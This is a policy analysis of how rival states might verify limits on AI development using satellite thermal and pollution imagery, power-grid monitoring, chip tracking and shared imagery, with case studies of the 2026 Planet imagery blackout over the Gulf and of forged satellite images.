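An empty hall with cooling units outside might never receive chips, so an agreement would need evidence that a building is in use. Thermal images could provide some, because a chiller or transformer under load is warmer than an idle one. SatVu says one of its images covers 16 square kilometers, more than four times the area of the Abilene campus, so a single image could show which buildings at a large site are active.

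A single thermal image is weak evidence of a data center, since sunlight also warms roofs and metal. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2025) suggests looking at how a site's temperature changes over the day. The chips in a working data center run and need cooling around the clock, so its temperature may stay within a narrow range while its surroundings warm and cool. An analyst would need several images of the same site, including some taken at night.

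Most claims about what thermal satellites can do at data centers come from SatVu, which sells the images. Clouds block thermal infrared, although the company advertises monitoring "regardless of weather". The images show heat that reaches the outside of a building, from which an analyst may infer activity inside, though a SatVu vice president told Payload, a space industry newsletter, that they show "sort of what is happening underneath the structure". SatVu's best-known example, thermal imagery of a bitcoin mine in Rockdale, Texas, came from its first satellite, whose camera later failed.

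Evidence from others is mixed. Thermal cameras on drones found hot cooling units at Abilene and running turbines at Southaven, but drones take much sharper pictures than satellites, and a rival government is unlikely to let one fly over a secret site. A story from the Pulitzer Center, an American nonprofit that supports journalism, presents 25 years of satellite images as evidence that a data center in Pando, Uruguay, produces a heat island visible from space. The study of sites near Tokyo found hardly any warming. Both results may be correct, because a large building and its paving can warm a former field even when the servers are off. Coarse heat maps are therefore poor evidence that a data center is running. A better test of HotSat-2 would be to have analysts judge which buildings were running, then compare their answers with power records they had not seen.

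Exhaust may be a more reliable sign at some sites. *Quantifying AI data center nitrogen oxide (NOx) emissions from space* (2026) measured nitrogen oxides from the gas plant that powers Colossus 2. It used TEMPO, a NASA satellite instrument that measures air pollution hourly over the contiguous United States. Each TEMPO pixel covers 2 by 4.5 kilometers, which is far too coarse to show a building. But the turbines produce these gases only when they burn fuel, so the measurement is good evidence that the plant was running. It also comes from researchers who do not sell thermal images.

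The method does not work for a data center on the public grid, because the power stations that supply it also serve homes and factories, and nobody could pick out its share of their emissions from space. TEMPO also covers only North America, so it adds to the evidence about the United States, which outsiders can already observe better than any other country. A similar study of Inner Mongolia would need a different instrument.

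### What the computers are doing

SatVu's bitcoin mine illustrates that heat doesn't show what work produced it. A mine, a video service and an AI company can all run their machines day and night. Scher and Thiergart think satellites are unlikely to distinguish AI data centers from others. Epoch AI says that a building with giant chillers beside it is probably a data center, but the chillers don't show what kind.

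An agreement might also treat training a new AI model differently from inference, which is running a finished model for users. Parshall (2026), in *Detection of dark compute via grid-side power monitoring*, cites work by Kimpson and colleagues showing that changes in power use over time, measured at a facility's meter, can distinguish training from inference. A satellite that passes a few times a day can't record those changes. The operator and the power company can, but both answer to the government that a rival would be trying to check.

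Satellite images would hardly help enforce a rule about how companies use their chips, except by showing inspectors where to go. Enforcement would depend on inspectors, meters or reporting functions built into the chips. A rule about the number or size of sites could rely on images much more.

### Smaller sites and linked sites

Even the existence of a data center becomes uncertain when the site is small. Koopmanschap and Barten compared the cooling equipment that data centers of different sizes need with that on ordinary American commercial buildings.

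| Size in H100-equivalents | Power | Typical cooling | Other buildings with similar equipment |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10,000 | 10 MW | cooling towers or large water-cooled chillers | 3% have a cooling tower, or 43% of those over 18,500 m² |
| 1,000 | 1 MW | air-cooled chillers | 3% have central chillers |
| 100 | 0.1 MW | small packaged units | 43% have packaged units |

A center with 10,000 H100-equivalents could fit in about 2,000 square meters, and a row of tall cooling towers would look odd beside a building that small. Still, the United States has about 5.9 million commercial buildings, and 3 percent of them is around 177,000. Analysts would have to distinguish large towers on the ground from the smaller rooftop towers that many of these buildings have. A center with 100 H100-equivalents fits in a 12-meter shipping container, and its cooling equipment looks like a shop's.

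Small sites matter more if developers can train a powerful model across them. Conventional training needs all the chips close together, because they update a single copy of the model at every step. Newer methods based on DiLoCo divide the chips into groups that Parshall calls islands. Each island trains its own copy of the model for a while before exchanging updates with the others. Because the exchanges are less frequent, the islands can be far apart. In Parshall's simulations, this added only trivially to the total computing needed, unless there were many islands with little memory and slow connections. How much computing it would add for the largest models is still unknown.

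The minimum size of a dangerous site depends on what an agreement forbids. Of the eight proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compared, four set a strict limit on the total operations in a training run. Two set it at 10²⁷ operations, about twice what xAI used for its Grok 4 model, one at 10²⁵ and one at 10²⁴. Parshall calculates that a run of 10²⁷ operations would take roughly 20,000 H100 chips two years and draw an average of 32 megawatts. The lower rows of the table scale this result in proportion.

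| Limit on a training run | H100s needed to reach it in two years | Average power |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 10²⁷ operations | 20,000 | 32 MW |
| 10²⁵ operations | 200 | 0.32 MW |
| 10²⁴ operations | 20 | 0.03 MW |

Only the first site is above the 10-megawatt threshold for reliable detection. Satellite images might therefore help enforce the highest limit against a single secret site, but they would be of little use for the lower limits, even if no sites were linked. Koopmanschap and Barten expect the necessary limit to fall over time, because better algorithms need less computing to reach the same abilities. As the limit fell, images would become less useful, even if the cameras improved.

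The two-year period comes from a formula for the longest training run worth starting:

*T* = 1 / (*g*ₕ + *g*ₛ + *g*ᵢ)

The three terms are the yearly growth rates of computing per dollar, algorithmic efficiency and spending. A training run longer than *T* would finish after one that started later with better chips and methods. Parshall assumes that under a strict treaty the three would grow by 6, 50 and 3 percent a year. The formula uses the natural logarithm of each yearly growth factor, so the terms add up to about 0.49 and *T* is about two years. Monitors would have roughly that long to find a hidden project before it finished its run. If the treaty failed to slow research, faster progress would leave them less time.

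### Looking for hidden sites in the power grid

Electricity records could reveal clusters too small to spot in satellite images. Parshall studied clusters of 16 H100 chips, the largest that could go unregistered under a draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a California research group. With cooling, such a cluster draws about 26 kilowatts. An average American household draws 1.2 kilowatts, so the cluster would stand out on a home's meter.

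Businesses use more electricity, but most close at night. Their average load is typically about half their peak, while an AI cluster in constant use stays near its peak. In a measured sample of 796 buildings that average over 50 kilowatts, only 6 had an average load above 90 percent of their peak in a typical month. In a national model, about 7.5 of 492,000 did. A search for such steady loads would falsely flag about 8 buildings across the United States if the model is right, and about 3,700 at the measured sample's rate. The sample was not chosen to represent the country, but the almost 500-fold difference shows how much the inspectors' work depends on a false alarm rate that nobody has determined precisely.

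Power companies already find hidden loads of this size. By the early 2010s, cannabis growers in British Columbia were stealing about 850 gigawatt-hours a year at about 4,000 sites. Parshall estimates that each site drew 20 to 40 kilowatts. BC Hydro, the power company, compared the electricity entering parts of its network with what its customers' meters recorded. A gap that normal losses couldn't explain pointed to theft nearby. With about 9,000 measuring devices, BC Hydro eventually cut the theft by more than 80 percent.

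When other demand masks a cluster's load, grid data can't directly reveal the cluster, so Parshall uses the data to limit how many places inspectors would have to visit. In many scenarios, that number is similar to the roughly 30,000 inspections America's workplace safety agency carries out each year. A government policing companies on its own territory, the case Parshall considers, could afford that many.

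Two rival states would find these records harder to use, because the records belong to power companies and a government hiding a data center could alter or withhold them. Without a data-sharing agreement, a rival could get the records only by spying, and the signal would then be private. Public statistics, such as those for Ulanqab, combine many customers' electricity use and would not reveal one modest site.

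### Open sources among other ways of checking

Researchers who design AI agreements have treated satellite images as one tool among several. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) describes ten methods. Five need little or no permission from the suspected country: remote sensing, whistleblowers, energy monitoring, customs data and financial intelligence. Three are inspections, which need access to data centers, chip factories or AI developers. The last two rely on chips that report their location or their use.

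Commercial images and trade records let outside analysts use some of the methods in the first group, although governments have much better access to financial records and informants. Wasil and colleagues considered infrared images particularly promising for finding concealed sites, because heat is difficult to mask. The Tokyo results and the lack of distinctive cooling at small sites suggest this is too hopeful, at least for coarse images and small centers. Wasil and colleagues also suggested that states promise not to interfere with remote sensing, as they do in nuclear treaties. An AI agreement could extend this promise to commercial satellites.

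Later proposals make the link with inspections more explicit. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker et al., 2025) says that images, social media posts and news reports could help identify hidden data centers, especially when combined with inspections of suspect sites. It adds that suppliers' records could also help, because data centers need many specialized parts besides chips. Of the eight proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten reviewed, six include satellites and seven include on-site inspectors.

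Koopmanschap and Barten divide enforcement into keeping known chips under control, doing the same for new chips, and finding chips that are already hidden. They expect the search for hidden chips to fail first as the limit on computing is lowered. But if every new chip were tracked from the factory under an agreement, that search would only have to succeed once, when the agreement began. Few companies can make advanced AI chips or their memory, so tracking production is probably easier than searching for buildings indefinitely.

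Published estimates of how much could stay hidden also start from chip counts. Epoch AI had traced 15.7 million of about 20.2 million H100-equivalents to the companies that own them. Koopmanschap and Barten guess that further work could trace most of the rest, leaving around a million, or 5 percent of the total, unaccounted for. They can't rule out a deliberately hidden site of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents, though they think one at the top of that range would be hard to conceal.

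The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, is more confident. *Introducing Plan A*, an article about its scenario for a deal between the United States and China, reports an estimate that the two governments could track down 98.5 percent of existing chips by using customer records and the visibility of giant sites. But *Additional research for Plan A* says that the scenario's writers had different intuitions about covert projects and "continue to have substantial uncertainty".

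Accounting for 98.5 percent of Epoch AI's total would still leave about 300,000 H100-equivalents missing, a fifth of the computing capacity of Colossus 2. At the rate in Parshall's example, that many chips could complete a run of 10²⁷ operations in about seven weeks. If they were all at one site, they would draw around 480 megawatts, and analysts would have a good chance of noticing the site, though perhaps not within seven weeks. A project of 20,000 chips would be less conspicuous but would need two years for the same run, giving inspectors and whistleblowers much longer to find it.

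## The 2026 blackout of Middle East imagery and the attacks on Gulf data centers

On February 28, 2026, the United States and Israel began air strikes on Iran. The next day, Iranian drones hit Amazon data centers in the United Arab Emirates, and an Amazon site in Bahrain was also damaged. Within a week, the satellite company Planet, whose near-daily images had helped researchers find China's missile silos, began holding back new images of the Gulf. As a result, outside analysts were losing their most regular view of data centers that had become military targets.

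### From a four-day delay to an indefinite hold

Planet's customers can normally see new images within hours, but on March 6 the company imposed a 96-hour delay on those of the Gulf states and nearby conflict zones. Al-Monitor's *Leading satellite firm to hold back Gulf state images* (2026) reports that the delay did not apply to Iran. This exemption fits Planet's stated aim of protecting allied personnel and civilians from attack.

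A few days later Planet extended the delay to 14 days and added "all of Iran and nearby allied bases" to the area it covered. Breaking Defense's *Nowhere to hide* (2026) cites a customer notice from March 9, while the Columbia Journalism Review's *Blind Spots* (2026) dates the change to March 11.

On April 4 Planet told customers that the US government had asked all satellite imagery providers to withhold pictures of the region indefinitely. Planet's hold covered pictures taken since March 9. Under the 14-day delay, those taken before about March 21 should already have been available, so the company apparently withdrew some of them. It would now release images case by case, for urgent needs or in the public interest. *Satellite firm Planet Labs to indefinitely withhold Iran war images* (Shakil, 2026) reported that Planet expected this policy to last until the conflict ended.

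Planet relaxed the policy sooner than that. According to SatNews' *Breaking Orbital Silence* (2026), the company had quietly rolled back restrictions on its archive by July 5. The rollback seems to have been real, since Reuters later distributed a Planet picture of an airport in Saudi Arabia taken on September 18, but reports from November still describe access as only partly restored.

| Date in 2026 | Planet's policy |
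| --- | --- |
| March 6 | Four-day delay for the Gulf states and nearby conflict zones, but not Iran |
| March 9–11 | 14-day delay, extended to Iran and allied bases |
| April 4 | Indefinite hold, backdated to March 9, with case-by-case releases |
| By July 5 | Some archive restrictions lifted |

It is unclear how early the US government became involved. In March Planet denied that any government entity had requested the 14-day delay, according to Payload's *Planet Labs Extends Middle East Space Imagery Restrictions*. But three industry sources told Breaking Defense that US officials had quietly urged companies to limit public access. Both accounts could be true if the officials spoke to other companies, or if Planet did not count informal urging as a request. In April Planet said the government had asked every provider, but Vantor told Reuters that the government had not contacted it.

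Vantor's separate policy is older and in some ways stricter. It has never given news organizations pictures of American or allied forces, according to The Spokesman-Review's *Satellite companies restrict access to Middle East imagery amid Iran war*. During a conflict it may also limit who can order new images, or buy old ones, of places where allied forces are operating or that adversaries are attacking. The company says it makes these decisions alone and that its policies have been consistent for years, but its practice changed during the war. In March Vantor said it would not delay the pictures of Iran and other parts of the Middle East that it gives journalists for free. By April it had told Breaking Defense that it was slowing their distribution in the Persian Gulf.

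### Who could still see the pictures

Planet's satellites kept photographing the region throughout the blackout. According to Alta Grove's *Planet reports 42% increase in Q1 revenue* (2026), chief executive Will Marshall told investors on June 4 that all the company's "core customers" still had immediate access. Marshall said the hold was aimed at publication. Planet gave news organizations only the pictures it thought would cause no security problem.

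The blackout turned Planet's images from a public signal into a private one. Governments with contracts could still see the same buildings, but research institutes and reporters mostly couldn't, and nobody could easily cite a new picture in public. In the two-state game, a change like this can destroy cooperation even if each government's own evidence remains just as accurate.

### Whether the hold covered the UAE's AI sites

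The restricted area almost certainly included the data centers in the UAE, although Planet's notices did not single out data centers. Both March notices named the Gulf states, which include the UAE. *US satellite firm extends Middle East image delay* (Arana, 2026) reported on March 10 that Planet's newest available pictures were from March 6 across a zone running from Egypt to the Gulf states, Turkey and Djibouti. That zone contains the Amazon sites, Khazna's unfinished data center in Ajman and the much larger campus that OpenAI and its partners are building in Abu Dhabi.

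The first delay began five days after the strikes, so customers had a few days to look for damage at the Amazon sites. Planet released pictures of Dubai's Jebel Ali port from before and after an Iranian attack, so it was not yet withholding all images of the Emirates.

The gap lasted 118 days, from March 9 to July 5. xAI reportedly built its first Colossus cluster in 122 days, so a very fast builder could have nearly finished a similar cluster before Planet's public customers could get a picture of it. For a more typical project of 18 to 30 months, the gap would cover 13 to 22 percent of the construction time.

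Analysts could still get Sentinel-2 images of the Emirates for free. The European company Airbus continued to supply images of damage in Iran and neighboring countries, and one Airbus image costs in the low hundreds of dollars, according to CJR. A research group watching a handful of Emirati sites could probably have continued at moderate cost, but it would have lost Planet's near-daily record, which helps to date each stage of construction.

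A delay also does less harm to monitoring data center construction than to war reporting. The investigator Benjamin Strick told CJR that independent checks matter most in the first 24 to 72 hours after a strike, while people are still arguing about what happened. A data center built in April will still be there in July, and archived images can later show when it was built.

In the two-state game, where a state gains one point a year by cheating, a two-week delay in the evidence gives the cheater about 0.04 points, and a 118-day gap gives about 0.3. Both gains are small compared with the loss from a two-year pause in cooperation. The delay becomes much more serious if nobody knows whether the images will ever be released, because a state might then expect to escape punishment.

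### How Washington can stop the pictures

Since 1992, every American company that operates imaging satellites has needed a license from the National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration. The license lets the government order a company to withhold images for national security reasons, a power known as shutter control. CJR explains that because such an order applies to a satellite company and not a news publisher, it is largely insulated from a First Amendment challenge based on press freedom.

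The US government has never formally used shutter control. *When Washington Closes the Shutter* (Kruczek, 2026) describes how, in October 2001, at the start of the war in Afghanistan, a Pentagon mapping agency instead paid more than $1.9 million for exclusive rights to images of the country from Ikonos, then the only commercial satellite with one-meter resolution. News organizations had no comparable supplier and no government order to challenge in court. The deal lasted about five months, and Reporters Without Borders, a press freedom group, called it "disguised censorship".

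Buying every picture would be far harder now because Planet alone has more than 200 satellites and many of its competitors are outside the United States.

Foreign competition has already weakened one American restriction. Since 1997 the Kyl-Bingaman Amendment has barred American companies from selling images of Israel sharper than those available from foreign companies. In practice this meant a resolution limit of 2 meters for more than two decades. In 2020 regulators changed the limit to 40 centimeters after acknowledging that twelve companies in eight countries already sold sharper images than the old limit allowed.

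The broader rules on shutter control also changed in 2020. They now acknowledge that foreign satellites can produce much of the same data, and they limit any restriction to the "smallest area and for the shortest period necessary". An indefinite hold over much of the Middle East would be difficult to justify under that standard, and the government seems to have avoided having to justify one by asking for a voluntary hold.

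Planet had strong financial reasons to agree. In the quarter it reported that June, defense and intelligence customers, including foreign ones, provided $94.2 million of its roughly $127 million in revenue, or about 74 percent. *США ограничивают доступ к спутниковым снимкам Ирана и зон конфликта* (Рудич, 2026) summarizes a *New York Times* investigation that put the American defense and intelligence share of revenue as high as 59 percent at some satellite companies. A company that refused a request might lose contracts even if the government never threatened it.

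Other customers have much less influence. Some of Planet's competitors used the hold as a selling point, according to Alta Grove, but Planet's total revenue still grew by 42 percent. Its share price rose more than 16 percent in the days around the April announcement. Kruczek thinks investors expected the government to rely more on such companies as the war continued.

In 2022 American officials encouraged companies to publish satellite images of Russian forces in Ukraine. In 2026, with American forces exposed, they wanted companies to show restraint. Both positions had clear military reasons, but a rival would have good grounds to doubt that American companies will keep publishing evidence that Washington finds inconvenient.

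### Did withholding images protect anyone?

Satellite images can help an attacker choose targets and check the damage. The clearest case from the war is an Iranian missile attack on Muwaffaq Salti Air Base in Jordan on July 17, which killed three American soldiers. US officials told the *Wall Street Journal* that Iran had obtained high-resolution images from Chinese sources before and after the attack, according to Ynetnews' *Iran obtained Chinese satellite images before deadly strike on US troops* (2026). The officials did not name the suppliers or accuse the Chinese government of direct involvement.

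Beijing rejected the allegation and demanded evidence. Accusations based on secret intelligence usually face this difficulty, and the intelligence in this case was about who had looked at an image.

If the officials are right, the attack supports the view that satellite images can be dangerous, but it is a poor argument for restricting American companies, because Iran reportedly got its images from China. Analysts also told the *Journal* that such images were probably only one of Iran's sources, since it has its own satellites and informants and receives intelligence from Russia.

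CJR wrote in May that there was no evidence of Iran using images from any American vendor, which doesn't prove that it never did. Arab News' *Satellite firm extends Middle East image delay* (2026) notes that some space specialists think Iran could get commercial images through other adversaries of the United States. Outsiders might never learn of such a purchase. Planet's restrictions may also have prevented some use of its images. Still, the public case for an indefinite hold rests on what Iran might have done with American images, since nobody has shown that it used any.

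Chinese companies made the restrictions less effective. MizarVision, a Chinese firm that uses AI to analyze satellite images, supplied detailed pictures of the American military buildup that the *Global Times* published on January 30, a month before the war. MizarVision was still posting images of American forces in April. Washington imposed sanctions on it and two other Chinese firms in May, but the strike in Jordan came two months later. Kevin O'Connell, a former director of the US Office of Space Commerce, says that when American companies stopped providing images, foreign competitors, including Chinese ones, quickly offered pictures of the same places.

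It is less clear whose satellites took MizarVision's pictures. Breaking Defense says the company analyzes open-source imagery, so some of its material could come from outside China. If the company depends on Western suppliers, their restrictions might have more effect than the critics think.

Sam Lair of the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies agreed that adversaries shouldn't be able to use commercial images for targeting, but told CJR that a two-week delay solves that problem. His argument is convincing for aircraft, ships and troops, which can move long before a picture becomes available. It is less convincing for a radar station or a barracks, but an indefinite hold doesn't solve the problem for those either, because older pictures already show where they are.

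Lair guessed that embarrassment was the real reason for the hold. Before Planet's first delay, journalists had used its images to investigate a strike on a girls' school in the Iranian city of Minab that killed about 175 people. They concluded that an American missile was probably responsible, and a US military investigation later agreed, according to GIJN's *Satellite Companies Restrict Journalists’ Access to Images from the Iran War* (2026). Images also showed more damage to American bases than the government had acknowledged. The *Washington Post* later added to the count of damage using Iran's own satellite images.

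The evidence about motive is circumstantial, and officials may have wanted both to protect troops and to avoid bad news. The White House and the main intelligence agencies did not explain the request to CJR. But the government that asked for the hold was also one whose conduct the images could expose. An AI agreement would face the same conflict of interest if it relied on images from companies that one party could pressure.

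General Chance Saltzman, who heads the US Space Force, said in April that the growing difficulty of hiding wartime operations is "just the way it is". He wants war games to assume that the enemy has commercial satellite images.

### Where things stand in December 2026

Planet has restored some of its Middle East imagery, but restrictions remain. Militarnyi's *U.S. Pressures Satellite Companies to Restrict Access to Middle East Imagery* (2026) reports that the restrictions have covered Gaza, southern Lebanon and the areas around American forces. On December 2, NEWSru.co.il's *Коммерческие спутниковые компании ограничивают съемку Ближнего Востока* (2026) still reported that companies were limiting access to images of the region.

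Both articles draw on the *New York Times*. Militarnyi cites a November 11 opinion piece by the analyst Ollie Ballinger and the journalist Zach Toombs, and the other article appears to describe the same work, so the two should probably count as one source, written by people who oppose the restrictions.

The House Intelligence Committee has asked the Pentagon and the director of national intelligence for a new plan to regulate satellite companies. *US blocks satellite imagery to conceal the impact of its strikes* (Abdel-Ghani, 2026) says the plan would apply to companies with government contracts, while NEWSru.co.il says it would cover the whole industry, but chiefly the government's regular suppliers. The difference may be small in practice, because Planet, Vantor, Capella Space, Umbra and the American arm of ICEYE all have contracts with American intelligence agencies.

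In July the House Intelligence Committee had already approved a bill with a similar aim. According to its summary, the bill would enforce restrictions on contractors that make public "sensitive imagery that could harm national security". Payload's *Intel Authorization Act Proposes Limiting Commercial EO Access* concludes that this would effectively end the companies' power to regulate themselves. ICEYE asked for a role in designing the oversight, and Vantor said it was reviewing the bill.

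The summary does not define "sensitive imagery", and a large AI data center might qualify, since the Pentagon has backed xAI in the Southaven lawsuit. The restrictions also extend beyond foreign war zones, as Рудич lists Edwards Air Force Base in California among the places where pictures have gone missing. If the US government treated AI data centers like air bases, foreign analysts would lose American companies' pictures of American sites, but they could still use permits, Sentinel-2 images and pictures from foreign companies.

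### Whether a map of data centers helps an attacker

The political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman described the underlying problem in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (2020). A state will accept limits on its weapons only if it can see enough of its rival's to detect cheating. But the same monitoring can also reveal weaknesses that may make an attack easier. An agreement is possible only if some level of monitoring shows compliance without exposing either side to too much danger. They argue that this trade-off undermined arms control in Iraq after the 1991 Gulf War, among the great powers between the world wars, and between the United States and the Soviet Union in the Cold War.

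The two-state game can model both limits. With a discount factor of 0.9 and false alarms in 10 percent of years, the grim trigger sustains cooperation only if the alarm catches at least 21 percent of violations. Cooperation is then worth about 1.05 points a year to each state. If the openness needed for that alarm permanently raised a state's expected annual losses from attack by more than this amount, the state would be better off keeping its secrets and racing.

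Published maps of data centers might seem likely to fail this test, because the computers can't run for long without the outdoor cooling and power equipment that Epoch AI relies on for its estimates. A picture clear enough to check an estimate would also show an attacker where the site is vulnerable.

However, the map adds little for an attacker that is already well informed. Companies announce their largest sites, and the permit for the Abilene campus gives its coordinates. The United States and China also have their own spy satellites. Between those two countries, publishing the location of a known gigawatt site probably adds almost no danger, well under the limit in the example.

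Planet's restrictions could not have hidden a finished data center. Iran struck Amazon's buildings before the restrictions began, and delaying new pictures does not remove a building from old ones. Vantor's limits on buying archive images are more relevant to finished data centers, but they would help only if Iran could not get an older picture from anyone else.

Coe and Vaynman's argument is mainly about the states that make an agreement, but anyone can use a public map. A militant group or a small state without good satellites could learn more from it than the United States or China would. The map lists the sites in one place and gives their power capacity, a rough guide to their value. Two governments could reduce this risk by exchanging the data privately. They would still have a shared signal, but outside researchers could no longer check it for mistakes.

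A short delay is probably a better compromise than an indefinite hold. A government checking a limit on data centers can usually wait two weeks for a picture, because construction takes months, but an attacker deciding whether to strike a damaged site again would want one within days. A fixed delay that applied equally to pictures of both countries' sites would therefore protect the sites when they are most at risk and barely hinder monitors. An indefinite hold would hinder monitors far more without hiding the buildings any better.

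The trade-off is harder to avoid for sites that are not yet known. After the strikes on Amazon's data centers, a government might reasonably decide to spread its chips among small buildings or put them underground. Such sites are the hardest to find in satellite images, and a rival that found one would have trouble telling whether the owner was protecting its chips or cheating. An agreement could require each side to declare these sites, but declaring them would reveal the locations the owner was trying to hide.

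## Whether rival states can rely on the same images

While Planet was withholding new pictures of the Gulf, news agencies close to the Iranian state kept posting sharp satellite images that they said showed damage to American bases. In May 2026 the *Washington Post* used these images to count the damage and found far more than the US government had acknowledged. Iran was at war with the United States and had reason to exaggerate, so the case is a good test of whether one side's pictures can serve as evidence for the other.

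### Checking an enemy's pictures

The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Iran has hit far more U.S. military assets than reported* (2026) reprints the article along with its method. The reporters started with 128 Iranian images:

1. They matched each image to a real place, to confirm that it showed the location in its caption.
2. They looked for the same damage in free Sentinel-2 images, using several of the satellites' bands of light.
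3. They compared the Iranian images with sharp images from Planet, which were generally available only up to March 8.
4. They dropped 19 images because the comparison with Sentinel-2 was inconclusive. That left 109.
5. Two outside analysts, Sam Lair and William Goodhind, checked the results.

The reporters found no sign that Iran had manipulated any of the images. They counted 217 structures and 11 pieces of equipment damaged or destroyed at 15 American military sites. Ten of the structures did not appear in anything Iran had released, and the reporters found them by searching Planet's images. Where they had no sharp independent image, they counted one structure even if the Iranian picture seemed to show several, so the total is probably too low.

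To check Iran's images, the reporters needed a satellite that neither side controlled and an archive of older pictures. Sentinel-2 was still photographing the region, but its 10-meter pixels can show that a hangar burned and little more detail than that. Planet's archive showed what had stood at each base before the damage. Only Iran's images showed the damage sharply, and there would have been little reason to trust them without the other two sources. Evan Hill, one of the reporters, told CJR that newer Planet images would have let them be more precise and fully confident that the Iranian pictures were legitimate.

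This method is better at confirming that damage is real than at showing what Iran left out. Mark Cancian, a retired Marine colonel who reviewed the images, saw no stray craters and concluded that the attacks were precise. His conclusion seems too strong, because Iran chose which images to publish and was unlikely to include its misses.

US Central Command declined to comment on a detailed summary of the findings. A military spokesperson disputed experts' description of the damage as extensive but gave no specifics.

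Governments could use the same method for data centers. If Beijing released a sharp image of an undeclared American site, anyone could look for the cleared land and the new roof in Sentinel-2's archive and date them. Construction is slow, so they would have months of free images to check. Releasing the image would reveal something about how good Beijing's own satellites are, but it could avoid that by buying a commercial image of the same place.

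### Forged and altered images

Many of the satellite images that circulate during conflicts are fake. The table lists four cases with known or likely dates. The three from 2025 followed four days of fighting between India and Pakistan, and Pham (2025) described them in a France 24 article on May 16.

| What the image claimed to show | Posted | What exposed it | Time until exposure |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
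| Six craters at Jammu air base, India | May 11, 2025 | A Sentinel-2 image from the same day, with no craters | 5 days at most |
| Craters from a strike on an S-400 missile battery at Adampur, India | May 12, 2025 | A Sentinel-2 image from May 11, with no craters | same day |
| Close-up of a wrecked hangar at Bholari, Pakistan | May 12, 2025 | The original picture on Reddit and a Maxar image | 4 days at most |
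| A destroyed American radar in Qatar | probably February 28, 2026 | An older Google image of a base in Bahrain | 3 days at most |

*OSINT Field Notes #13* (Strick, 2026) reproduces the analyst Damien Symon's May 12 post exposing a doctored image of Adampur. The post had 770,000 views, while Pham puts the fake's views at over a million, a smaller gap than usual between a fake and its correction.

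The *Tehran Times*, a newspaper aligned with the Iranian state, spread the radar image, but the date is uncertain. The AI Incident Database's *Tehran Times* page gives February 28, while *Fact Check* (Thompson, 2026) mentions a post by the newspaper that day with no image attached. By March 3, Summers (2026), in *Fake footage of US-Iran war floods social media*, had traced the "before" picture to an American naval base in Bahrain and found a Google watermark in the "after" picture, which marks it as the product of Google's AI. *Fake AI satellite imagery spurs US-Iran war disinformation* (Chopra, 2026) reports that a row of cars stood in exactly the same places before and after the supposed strike.

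The Bholari and Bahrain fakes are harder cases than the other two because both places really had been hit. At Bholari, someone had used AI to make a real picture of the damaged hangar more dramatic. At the Bahrain base, genuine images showed damage to the same white dome that appeared in the fake. A low-resolution Sentinel-2 image would have shown change in roughly the right place and might have made either fake more believable. Exposing them took high-resolution images, which is a reason to be a little cautious about the *Post*'s check too.

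DW's *Fact check* (2026) argues that fakes took the place of real images when satellite companies restricted their images of the war. The restrictions also made fakes harder to disprove. When fake pictures of a burning terminal at Niamey airport in Niger circulated, Vantor exposed them with its own images. It could do so only because it had new images and was willing to talk about them.

Looking for errors inside the image is less reliable. Gibberish coordinates or smoke plumes copied from one oil tank to the next exposed some fakes, but better software will presumably stop making these mistakes. One detection tool rated a fake picture of burning oil fields as AI-generated with 73 percent confidence, and DW warns that such tools are known to raise false alarms. Google's watermark identifies only images made with Google's AI.

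Google briefly made the problem worse on July 30, 2026, when it added a tool to Google Earth that let users generate images of real places by typing what they wanted to see there. In the Federation of American Scientists' *Google Introduces Deepfake Satellite Imagery* (2026), Korda describes using it to put a fake Russian missile silo beside a real one. OPB's *Google pauses AI satellite images, after fears of deepfakes in the sky* (2026) reports that Google withdrew the tool a day later, after people shared pictures that appeared to break its rules. Axios' *Google yanks satellite image editor after deepfake outcry* (2026) reports Google's defense that the generated images carried watermarks and never appeared in the main version of Google Earth that others see. Korda replied that a casual viewer won't check a watermark, and that researchers had quickly disproved Google's assurance that people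 could rely on it.

Map services also hide real sites. The Russian company Yandex covered a military site near St. Petersburg with copied squares of forest. The Finnish broadcaster Yle reported the edit in August 2026, and Strick notes that other companies' images show the buildings that Yandex hid. Demokraatti's *Selvitys* (2026) reports that Yandex has blurred nearly 120 places near Russia's western border, including three nuclear power plants. Korda told Swedish television that such censorship isn't worth the trouble, since analysts can use other suppliers.

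Images altered before they reach the buyer should worry treaty negotiators more than anything on social media. In 2013, Hans Kristensen bought an aerial photograph of Volkel Air Base in the Netherlands and found that someone had replaced a weapons storage area with trees, fields and invented roads. If two governments got all their images from one supplier, both could receive the same forgery.

### Waiting for confirmation

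Analysts exposed the fakes whose dates are known within five days. That is fast enough for an agreement on data centers, which take months to build, but too slow for a crisis. India and Pakistan fought for four days, so a forgery posted on the first day could have gone unexposed until after the fighting ended.

States could agree to respond to an image only after a second, independent satellite had confirmed it. In the two-state game, suppose each satellite raises a false alarm in 10 percent of years and catches 60 percent of violations, with independent errors. Both satellites would then raise a false alarm in 1 percent of years, and both would catch 36 percent of violations.

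| | One source | Two sources that must agree |
| --- | --- | --- |
| False alarms | 10% | 1% |
| Violations caught | 60% | 36% |
| Smallest discount factor, grim trigger | 0.53 | 0.59 |
| Value of cooperation at a discount factor of 0.9 | 1.05 | 1.83 |

The states need to be slightly more patient, but cooperation is worth far more to them because false alarms rarely end it. The benefit would be smaller if the sources shared errors, for instance because both sets of analysts used the same flawed cooling model. The second source also can't be the accused state, which would never confirm a violation.

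### Shared flights under Open Skies

The Open Skies Treaty came closest to giving rivals the same pictures. President Eisenhower suggested mutual photographic flights in 1955, but the Soviet Union dismissed the idea as spying. NATO members and former members of the Soviet bloc signed the treaty in 1992. It took effect in 2002 with the United States and Russia among its members, but China never joined.

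Each member had to accept a yearly quota of unarmed flights over its entire territory. The observing country gave at least 72 hours' notice of its arrival and then proposed a route. The observed country had officials on the plane and could insist on supplying the plane. Members inspected each type of aircraft and its cameras before it could fly.

The Open Skies Treaty limited optical cameras to a resolution of 30 centimeters, enough to tell a tank from a truck. It allowed only equipment that was commercially available to all members, so no country could gain an advantage from a secret sensor. The sharpest satellite images widely sold today happen to have the same resolution.

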